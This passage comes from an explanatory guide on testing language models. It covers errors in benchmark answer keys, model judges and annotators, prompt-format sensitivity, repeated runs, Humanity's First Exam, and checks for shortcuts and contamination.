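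Costs depend heavily on the expertise required. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) paid master's students 16 euros an hour to check models' answers to math problems against reference answers. At that rate, checking 3,000 answers for 3 minutes each would cost 2,400 euros. At the high end, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by specialists in many fields, offered $500,000 in prizes for the best questions. That comes to $200 for each question in the final set, before any payment for reviewing.

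### Errors in answer keys

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions from MMLU, 100 from each subject. The experts checked whether the question and its options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key listed that option. Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. In roughly a third, the key was wrong, possibly because software had misread the textbook the questions came from. Errors in other subjects included an econometrics question that refers to a missing "equation 16" and a formal logic question in which one formula is counted as correct and an equivalent one as wrong.

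To see what a 6% error rate does to a score, suppose that all the errors are wrong keys. Let a be the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly and b the share of faulty questions on which it happens to give the wrong answer in the key. Then

s = 0.94a + 0.06b

A model that is always right has a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 94%, however many questions the test has.

Errors in the key can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model with a = 0.97 and b = 0 scores 91.2%. A worse model, with a = 0.94, scores 91.4% if it matches half of the wrong keys, because it has memorized them or because it shares the misconceptions of the people who wrote them. Gema and colleagues saw large changes in rank when they removed faulty questions. In virology, one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first, and its score rose from 57% to 93%.

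Difficult tests are especially prone to errors because of how their makers choose questions. Phan and colleagues tried candidate questions on leading models, kept the ones the models failed, and put those through two stages of human review. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so this filter lets faulty questions through. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 have wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the others. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions and none of the faulty ones, so the error rate has risen from 5% to 21% by the time the reviewers start looking for errors.

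The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes an audit of the exam by FutureHouse, a research organization. The audit found that published literature contradicted about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers or showed them to be misleading. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. The exam's makers then did their own check and put the rate at 18%.

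In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models and a final decision by their own experts. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so a repaired question did not necessarily have a wrong answer. The corrections raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 33% to 43% on the text questions, and from 14% to 52% on those with a corrected question or answer. Models helped to find errors and suggest repairs, so some corrections may have favored the way models answer, although experts made the final decisions.

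Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 older tests to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave every question to several models and inspected those that at least one model got wrong. Of 300 school arithmetic problems from SVAMP, they discarded 27 as badly written and corrected the answers for 3 others. One problem begins "You had 14 bags with equal number of cookies" and asks how many bags there are, but the answer in the key was 2.

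For most of the 15 tests, errors in the answer key accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. The remaining failures were real, but the errors had made them easy to dismiss. For example, in early 2025 most of the models tested failed a question that said stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea because "it got full of ink" and asked whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

Using models to find errors in an answer key greatly reduces the number of questions people have to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked only the questions in its statistics exams that no model, or just one, had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high school exam. However, this method can't find a wrong key that matches the models' answers, so the corrections mostly raise scores, while errors that inflate scores remain. A random sample checked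 by people, like the one Gema and colleagues used, doesn't have this bias.

### Concepts on which competent people disagree

Some disagreements remain even after everyone has read the text and the instructions carefully. One of the Reddit posts in the study by Mancoridis and colleagues is by a 19-year-old who is worried because his girlfriend is secretive with her phone. The psychologists had to say whether he shows naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people act from selfish motives, and they could reasonably disagree.

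A majority vote gives each question a single right answer even when the experts disagree. Suppose three psychologists make 100 such judgments, agreeing on 70 and splitting two to one on 30. They would average 90% when scored against the majority answers, even though their own votes helped determine those answers. A model that scores 90% has then done as well as the experts, and the answers marked wrong may be defensible.

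Dropping the disputed items is simplest, but it leaves only the easy cases, and a model may misunderstand the concept in the borderline ones. A tester can instead make the rule more specific, for example by naming the dictionary that settles how many syllables "fire" has. Where no such rule exists, the tester can score each answer by its share of the experts' votes, so an answer chosen by two of three experts earns two-thirds of a point.

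It helps to separate real disagreement from missing information. Gema and colleagues found that MMLU's law questions are based on American law, but this isn't always stated, so a lawyer from another country might correctly choose a different option. Zhai and colleagues found that 37% of the answers to mathematics questions that failed their initial check were definitely wrong. For those in engineering and the humanities, the reviewers couldn't decide about most of the answers, though reviewers with other expertise might have settled some.

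### Models as graders

Because free-text answers are so expensive to grade by hand, many researchers use another language model to grade them. The prompt for a model judge contains the question, the reference answer, the answer to be graded and instructions on what counts as correct. The judge outputs a verdict or a score, which a program records. Grading this way is easier than answering the question, since the judge only has to check whether the two answers match in meaning. It also differs from grading without a reference answer, as when models assess their own answers.

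Afzal and colleagues compared how GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and their paid annotators graded 1,000 answers from each of three sets of math problems. The model and the annotators agreed on 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of the answers. The researchers had balanced the sets so that half of the answers were correct, which puts chance agreement at 50% and kappa between about 0.82 and 0.90. This agreement is higher than that between Gema's experts in some subjects, although checking the solution to a math problem leaves less room for opinion.

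A judge that wrongly rejects 9% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 9% of incorrect ones can distort a model's score. A model that is right 90% of the time will score (0.90 × 0.91) + (0.10 × 0.09) = 0.828, or about 83%. A model that is right half the time will still score 50%, because the two kinds of error cancel out. The gap between the two models therefore looks smaller than it is. If people have graded a sample of the answers, the tester can estimate both error rates and correct the score: (0.828 − 0.09) / (0.91 − 0.09) = 0.90.

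This correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors for every model. Judges can favor long answers or answers in a familiar style, and models differ in how they write. Feser and Tschisgale tested for this kind of bias by comparing the expert scores for their physics explanations with those of 11 automated scorers. Nine were smaller systems trained on graded answers, and two were language models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, which received the experts' scoring rules in the prompt. The scorers matched the experts on 67% to 78% of the explanations. GPT-4.1 scored too low in 23% of cases and too high in only 4.5%.

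The experts had also rated the language of each explanation from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling. With all 11 scorers, explanations in weaker language were more likely to be scored too low, after allowing for the student's understanding of the physics. Each point lost for language multiplied the odds of too low a score by between 1.3 and 3.9, which would raise a 10% risk to between 13% and 30%. The association was statistically significant for only five scorers, and the study used a single question in one language, but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that all 11 erred in the same direction. Good language led to too high a score with only two of the smaller systems.

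Earlier research found the same bias in teachers, so replacing the model with a person may not remove it. In tests of language models, the bias is likely to affect small models and models answering in a language they write badly. Graders may mark their correct free-text answers wrong. A high overall rate of agreement with experts doesn't rule this out, because the disagreements may all concern the same kind of answer.

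### Models as annotators

Models can also write the answer key. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) wanted image classifiers that use concepts a person can read, such as the color of a bird's nape. Paying experts to list and label such concepts was a major obstacle, so they had GPT-3 write 500 descriptive sentences for each category and drew the concepts from those. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the concept in each of many film and business reviews because no human labels existed.

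In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale. A model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages of text. Software grouped similar tags, and a model named the groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts. The team then trained a smaller model to apply these concepts to new text. Having one person annotate each passage would have cost $110 million, at 3 minutes a passage and $50 an hour.

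Madsen and colleagues used a model judge to rate how relevant the labels were, and on small samples people gave slightly higher ratings than the judge. But they didn't think a judge could settle whether the concepts made sense to people, since one model may give a high rating to a fluent name that another model has given to a meaningless group. They therefore showed nine people lists of words typical of 100 of the concepts, without the names. In 55% of responses, the participants found a recognizable concept, and in 17% they found none. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written them. The model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from neighboring concepts between 2.08 and 2.72.

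The study is good evidence that the model names concepts at least as well as people do, but it covers a tiny part of the collection and doesn't show that each passage has the right labels. Testing one model against a key written by another is also risky. If both models learned the same misconception from similar training data, the score will be too high. If the tested model is the better of the two, it will lose points where its answer is right and the key is wrong.

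A tester who relies on a model as grader or annotator therefore still needs people to check a sample. The sample should be random and should include answers from every model under test, weakly written answers and borderline cases of the concept. If people check n items and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong thus takes about 300 items without a single error.

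*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, combined the two kinds of checking. A model that hadn't helped make the 1,533 items looked for faults, and people read whatever it flagged. They also read 119 items it hadn't flagged and found no faulty answers, which puts the upper limit on the error rate among unflagged items at about 2.5%. Related items give less evidence about the error rate than independent ones. *VeRA* (2026), which describes a system that generates new versions of math problems, found no errors in 209 generated problems, for a limit of 1.4%. But the problems came from only 149 families, and members of a family share the program that computes their answers. Counting each family once raises the limit to 2.0%.

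## Wording the prompt and choosing the answer format

A tester with a correct answer key can still get a misleading result by asking the question badly. The tester has to decide how to word the question, whether to include worked examples, whether to let the model reason first, and whether to have it pick from a list or write its own answer. The tester also chooses between scoring the text the model produces and comparing the probabilities it assigns to different texts. Any of these choices can cause a false negative, in which a model that understands the concept fails the test because of how the question was asked.

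### What speaks for each choice

The reference answer to "Is this a haiku?" is "yes" for the poem about rain on a tin roof. A model that follows the traditional Japanese requirements might answer "no" because no word in the poem points to a season. Adding "by the usual school definition" to the question would prevent this. Adding the syllable rule itself would go too far, because the model could then answer correctly by counting syllables, even if it didn't know what a haiku is.

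Worked examples are questions with answers that the tester places before the real question. They show the model which definition the tester means and what an answer should look like, but they can also contain a pattern that the model copies. If every poem labeled "yes" mentions the weather, the model may label the next poem by whether it does too. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models could follow the rules of invented languages. They avoided this problem by describing the rules in words and giving no sample of correct output. They also wrote nearly every prompt in three versions and ran each model 50 times per rule. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it.

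Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers matters most when a concept takes several steps to apply. Suppose a model is asked whether a three-line poem has the right syllable counts. If it may only reply "yes" or "no", it has to work out all three counts before it produces its first word. If it can write first, it can count each line and use those counts in its answer. Short answers are cheaper and easier to grade, and they show what a model can do without written reasoning. But a tester who wants to know whether a model can use a concept has little reason to forbid such reasoning. Zimmerman and colleagues tested one model, Qwen, with and without step-by-step reasoning, because they expected the reasoning to change how strongly familiar word patterns influenced it.

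Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade because a program can compare letters, and nobody has to decide whether two phrasings mean the same thing. But scores can be too high, because guessing often succeeds and a model can sometimes find the answer from the options alone, without using the question. Scores can also be too low, because a model may work out the correct answer and then give the wrong letter. Free text makes guessing almost useless and shows what kind of mistake the model made, but the grader can fail to recognize correct answers. Some tasks, such as writing a haiku, require free text.

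### Formatting and crude scoring

Early work on prompts found that details with no bearing on the meaning could change a score enormously. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, took 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and varied only the layout of the prompt. They changed capital letters and spacing, replaced the colon after a label such as "Answer" with another separator, or numbered the options with Roman numerals instead of letters. For each task, they measured the spread:

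spread = highest accuracy in any format − lowest accuracy in any format

With ten randomly chosen formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions.

The choice of format could also change which of two models scored higher. Sclar and colleagues compared two sizes of LLaMA-2, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least 2 points in a different format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. A confidence interval for the score in one format includes uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of format, so Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting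 the range of scores across several formats.

Two years later, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of this sensitivity came from the scoring. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats. The multiple-choice tests are usually scored the way MMLU originally was, by taking the most probable option as the answer and ignoring what the model would have written. This can go wrong if the model would have begun its reply with "The correct answer is", because the probabilities of the option letters at the start of the reply may have little to do with the answer it would have given.

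On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under this method ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judge graded Gemma-2's full replies, the average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models in the study also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings from different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

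A model judge isn't always necessary. For the mathematics test, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognized equivalent expressions, and its results were as stable as the judge's. Their explanation also fits a result from the earlier study, where spreads were even larger when a program required the start of the reply to match the expected answer exactly.

But individual answers can change even when the average score hardly does. For each test, Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions, each asked in all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the grade differed for at least one template. The figure was 48% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 14% for ARC-Challenge, which was answered by Gemma-2, whose average had hardly moved. Some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes largely canceled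 out.

A model that gave a wrong answer 2.6% of the time, independently on each attempt, would get 27% of questions wrong at least once across 12 templates. So the choice of template now matters much less for comparing models than Sclar and colleagues feared, provided that the grader reads the answers correctly. But one unlucky phrasing can still mislead a tester who uses only a few questions to decide whether a model has a particular concept.

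Evidence from newer models is similar. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded all 18 items of a questionnaire and gave both versions to eight models, ten times each. The averages from the two versions had a correlation of 0.99. However, the items are opinion questions with no right answers, so they can't show how rewording affects accuracy.

### Questions about language and measured probabilities

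Instead of asking a question, testers can compare the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. To test subject-verb agreement, for example, they can give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". A model that has learned the rule should give "are" the higher probability, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Alternatively, testers can quote the beginning of the sentence and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

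*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking a model questions with measuring the probabilities it assigns to text, using six models. One task tested whether the model preferred "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview", and another whether it preferred "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied". Measuring probabilities generally worked as well as asking, or better. The further a question departed from simple word prediction, the less its results agreed with the measured probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer questions about a grammatical rule doesn't prove that it lacks the rule.

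A question's task demands are the work it requires beyond understanding the concept being tested. To answer "Which sentence is better English? Reply with 1 or 2", a model must understand the instruction, compare both sentences, match its preference to a number and write only that number. A mistake at any step counts as a failure of grammar. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank argued that task demands hurt small models most, which would explain why the small models in their study did worse on grammar when asked to judge sentences.

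Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, compared two ways of testing models' grammar in 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending. They counted how often each model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, and how often it picked that sentence when asked to reply with 1 or 2. In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the 1-billion-parameter instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 scored 22.8 points lower when asked to choose than when its probabilities were compared. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the gap was 3.8 points.

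The gap also depended on the model's developer. Chen and Jumelet tested six model families. For four of them, the table gives the average accuracy over all 101 languages of the largest instruction-trained model tested in each family.

| Model | Comparing probabilities | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76% | 82% |

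Guessing would get 50% by either method. After correction for chance, Llama 3 scored 0.58 by probabilities and 0.15 by questions, so a tester who used only questions would conclude that it knew almost nothing about agreement. Gemma 4 scored higher by questions than by probabilities. Before it was trained to follow instructions, it scored 86% by probabilities and 84% by questions. The training lowered the probability score by more than 9 points and the question score by only 2. Chen and Jumelet couldn't identify the cause, because none of the developers has published its training procedure.

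Probabilities depend on the surrounding text, just as answers do, so they are an imperfect measure of what a model knows. When Chen and Jumelet put a short statement such as "This is a sentence in German" before each sentence, written in that sentence's language, the average score for instruction-trained models rose from 78% to 81%. A small gap between the results from probabilities and answers can also be uninformative. In the languages with the least text, even the scores from probabilities were often close to chance, so the models had little knowledge that a better question could have revealed. The study covers only agreement, and the models had to answer without reasoning first.

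Measuring probabilities is harder for a concept such as haiku. A tester could supply the first two lines of the poem about rain and compare "and goes back to sleep", which has the required five syllables, with "and goes back to dreaming", which has six. A model might give the first a higher probability because "back to sleep" is a common phrase, so the tester would also need pairs in which the more common phrase has the wrong number of syllables. Lines of different lengths are also hard to compare, because each extra word usually lowers the probability of the whole line. And many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. Hu and Levy reported that OpenAI withdrew much of this access for one of its models just before the conference accepted their paper.

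### Asking more than once

Testers often set the randomness in a model's choice of words to zero so that its answers don't vary between runs. At that setting, the model should choose the most likely word every time. This doesn't always work with models that run on a company's servers. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of how models respond to invented words, found that such models still gave varying answers.

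Miller recommended repeated runs to make a score more precise, and they also show how the errors are distributed. If a model is asked about 100 poems in four different wordings and gets 90% right in each, the number it gets right in all four can be anywhere from 60, if it misses different poems each time, to 90, if it always misses the same ones.

If the errors are independent, the model gets 0.9⁴ = 0.656 of the poems right in all four wordings, or about 66. If it fails on the same ten poems every time, it gets 90. Mixtures fall in between. If the model always fails on five poems and makes independent errors on the other 95, it gets about 77. The number could drop to 60 if the model never failed on the same poem twice, but that would take an odd coincidence or wordings that each cause errors on different poems. All these models have the same agreement score.

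If only about 66 poems survive, the errors aren't tied to particular poems. The model probably has a workable rule but applies it unreliably, for example by sometimes miscounting syllables. Letting it reason at greater length might help. If 90 survive, the tester should look at what the other ten have in common. They may contain words like "fire", whose syllables the model counts differently, or the model may be requiring a season word, or the answer key may be wrong.

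But consistent answers don't prove that a model has the concept. A model that only counts lines will also get the same poems right and the same poems wrong every time. Inconsistent failures are better evidence of partial knowledge, but only after allowing for luck. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four tries.

Both patterns occur in *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on changes in land use seen in satellite images. Each model answered 226 questions three times. GPT-6.1 Terra, an OpenAI model, averaged 78%, and DeepSeek Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averaged 81%. Terra got 40 questions wrong every time and 20 wrong some of the time, while DeepSeek Flash got 23 wrong every time and 49 some of the time. A single run would not have shown this difference. DeepSeek Flash answered more questions correctly at least once, but Terra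 answered more correctly in all three runs (166 against 154). If Terra's errors had been independent from one run to the next, it would have answered only about 108 correctly in all three.

Repeating a question unchanged also provides a baseline for measuring the effect of changing it. In *Robots in the City* (2026), two models chose between pairs of pictures showing different street robots or none. When the researchers repeated a trial exactly, the models made the same choice 81% and 82% of the time. When they also swapped the pictures from left to right, this fell to 74% and 75%. The swap therefore accounted for only about 7 points of the inconsistency, but without the exact repeats, the researchers might have attributed all of it to the order. The swap made almost no difference where the models strongly preferred one picture. If concept tests work the same way, the order of the options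 will matter most for borderline cases, which often show the boundaries of a model's concepts.

Some studies combine repeated answers by majority vote, which gives a single answer but hides the model's unreliability. If runs are independent, the majority of three is right 78% of the time for a model that is right on 70% of runs, and 22% of the time for a model that is right on 30%. Testers who use a majority vote should also report the result of each run.

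### Humanity's First Exam

The largest recent test of this kind of reliability is Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026). Kelly and colleagues point out that most benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve, although the same model may fail at things people find easy. Their exam has 544 simple questions in 20 categories, such as counting objects, basic arithmetic and following a strict instruction. One question asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

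To build Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind researchers drew up a list of separate skills from social media posts about AI models' elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions that were each meant to test one skill. A question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail it. Each question that qualified became the first in a family of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the other three change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

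To get credit for a family of four questions, a model must answer each question correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers in a row. The five best of the 18 models got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single try, but they got credit for an average of only 85.8% of the families. On a looser measure, which credits a model for solving a family at least once in repeated tries, all five scored 100%.

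Faisal reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got full credit for 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten full credit for only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). Its mistakes must have been concentrated in a few families, though it got at least one answer right in every family. In the poem example, Astra is much closer to the model that keeps failing on the same ten than to the one whose errors are scattered.

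The scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused a failure. Requiring 16 correct answers out of 16 is also a severe standard. Faisal reports that the people who tried the seed questions were right 90.8% of the time on a single attempt. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time, and falling short would not show that they didn't know how to count.

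*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions include an image and 228 are text only. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols, perhaps because a model that misreads a picture then reasons from the wrong information.

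Whether a visual error is a false negative depends on what the tester is claiming. A model that answers wrongly about the neon sign because it mistakes a blue letter for a green one may still know what "third" and "blue" mean. The error counts fully against a claim that the model can read signs in photographs, but it is weak evidence against a claim that the model understands the concepts. The tester can check by listing the sign's letters and their colors in text and asking again.

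## Ruling out memorised answers and surface cues

Asking a question in several wordings shows how reliably a model answers it, but not why its answers are right. The model may be using a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer on the test without requiring the concept, such as the number of lines in a poem. Its training data may also contain the test questions or their answers, which is called contamination. To rule out either explanation, a tester changes the test so that applying the concept still gives the right answer but relying on the cue or the memorized answer does not.

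### Removing or reversing a cue

Researchers learned from natural language inference how much shortcuts matter. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" implies "A man is making music" and contradicts "Nobody is on the stage".

No one can tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the hypotheses from two large datasets. It got 67% right on one and 53% on the other, while guessing would get about a third right. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had often used words such as "nobody" or "never" to contradict the premise, and the classifier could use these words as cues. Adam Poliak and colleagues found similar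 cues in several other datasets the same year.

Removing the premise can show that a dataset contains a cue, but not whether a model that sees the premise uses that cue. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen tested this by writing sentence pairs for which a suspected cue gave the wrong answer. They suspected that models treated a hypothesis as implied whenever all its words appeared in the premise. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but doesn't imply it. BERT, which scored about 84% on a standard test, did far worse than guessing on pairs like this.

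A haiku test can use the same method. Suppose the tester prints the real haiku on a single line and prints poems with the wrong syllable counts on three lines. A model that only counts lines would score 0% on this version, compared with 100% when the other poems were sonnets and 50% when every poem had three lines. A score far below chance is strong evidence that the model is counting lines, because a model that simply found the poems difficult would score about 50%.

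### Hiding the question

For multiple-choice tests, the corresponding check is to hide the question and show only the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on some items from each test and scored it on others. The table shows some of the results, with chance-corrected scores in the last column.

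| Test | Guessing | Options only | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |

MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number per question from MMLU's four to ten. This made guessing less successful, but the trained model did slightly better, perhaps because model-written options differ in style from the rest. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, originally had four options per question, and picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. A later version cut the options to two, but this didn't remove the cues.

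These scores measure the cues in the tests, but models normally take the tests without this special training. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model that can see the question doesn't have to use the cues.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested how well models can pick the right answer without seeing the question and without being trained to do so. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 1,000 questions from each of three tests. With the question hidden, every model scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Letting the models reason first helped in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, and longer reasoning helped only slightly.

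Balepur and colleagues then read 180 of the models' written explanations. Some described plain shortcuts. For example, one question asked which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the options without the question, picked the engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it picked the bottle.

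More often, the explanations described recalling facts about the options, ruling out false statements or guessing the missing question. On ARC, a model's guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when it then chose the correct option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. A written explanation may not describe how the model chose. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some questions were in the training data, though no guess repeated a question word for word.

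A model may even need the concept being tested to answer correctly with the question hidden. Suppose the hidden question is "Which of these is a haiku?" If the options are three sonnets and a haiku, a model can pick the haiku by its length. But if all four are three-line poems and only one has lines of five, seven and five syllables, a model that consistently picks that one has probably noticed the syllable counts.

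### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. When the tester hides the questions, the model still picks the correct option for 45 of them: 40 that it had answered correctly before and 5 that it had got wrong.

The 40 answers that were right both times are weak evidence that the model has the concept, because it could have found them from the options alone. The other 55 questions are a better test, and the model got 40 of them (73%) right when it could see the question. Guessing would have given about 14, so the model must be getting information from the questions. The chance-corrected score on these 55 is 0.64, compared with 0.73 on the whole test.

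However, the tester can't conclude that the model used a shortcut on the 40 questions it got right both times. Some of those answers were probably luck. If the options gave away the answers to k of the original 80 and the model guessed the rest, then

k + (80 − k)/4 = 40

and k is about 27, which leaves 13 lucky guesses. Even on those 27, the model may have used the concept when it could see the question. A student who can do long division may also notice that only one of the options is a whole number.

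*BenchMarker* (2026) describes a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests. To look for shortcuts, the toolkit has three strong models answer each question from the options alone and takes a majority vote. Whether it flags a question depends partly on how the models succeeded. Models did much better on questions they could also answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on the questions the toolkit flagged as having shortcuts. Throwing out every question that a model can answer from the options would therefore remove many sound questions.

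A tester can avoid the problem by hiding the options and having a model compare the written answer with the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared this method with multiple choice on a set of difficult mathematics problems, using a program to establish which of a model's free answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the multiple-choice results scored 0.26 against the program's verdicts. In most of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself. Matching against the reference answer scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the grader.

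### Searching for contamination and writing fresh questions

Removing the answer options doesn't help if the model has memorised the answer. Suppose 30 of 100 questions are in a model's training data, and it gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. It scores (0.30 × 1) + (0.70 × 0.60) = 0.72, or 72%, although it would get only 60% of new questions right.

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. In their study of invented languages, Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, which appeared one to four times in some of the collections, always in an unrelated context. They also checked whether word patterns in those collections predicted the correct translations. The patterns did so for only one of 12 versions of the translation prompts, and no longer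 did for that one when the researchers took word order into account.

Searching the training data for a test question can miss versions that someone has reworded or translated, and most companies don't publish their training data. Finding a question there doesn't prove that the model memorized it. When a search isn't possible, a tester can write new questions and keep them private until the test is over.

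The new questions need to be as difficult as the old ones. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, tested whether models can work out what code does. Turning a finished program back into readable code loses the original names of its variables, and a language model can suggest new ones. If it suggests good names for a textbook function, it may have recognized the function. Asjad therefore used 25 textbook functions and wrote 20 new ones after fixing the analysis plan. The two groups were similar in length, number of loops and other measures of difficulty.

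Asjad measured how much closer the suggested names were to the originals than names shuffled at random. For Claude Sonnet 5, the advantage was 0.110 on textbook functions and 0.072 on new ones. For a model from another company, it was 0.137 and 0.105. Memory may explain part of the difference between textbook and new functions, but not the models' success on the new ones.

But Asjad then scrambled the placeholder names in the new functions so they no longer showed which values went where, and the quality of the suggested names hardly changed. The models may have relied on the remaining operations and loops, or on expectations about what such code usually contains. Even when new questions keep a model from recalling particular answers, it can still rely on habits that usually give the right answer.

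### Changing names, numbers and options

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones and allows a direct comparison with the originals. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, did this with 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They turned each question into a template with blanks for names and numbers, and filled it in 50 different ways. This gave them 50 tests of 100 questions, all with the same reasoning steps as the originals. They also made harder versions by adding two clauses to the problem, and versions with one added clause that did not affect the answer.

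| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two harder clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |

Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which is what contamination would produce. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. A model's score could also vary noticeably between sets of new questions. Gemma 2's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart.

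Some of the drop could be chance, which weakens the evidence for contamination. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the original score as exact when they tested for statistical significance. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued that it should be treated as a sample too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under this assumption. GPT-4o showed no drop, so its original score did not depend on memory of particular names and numbers.

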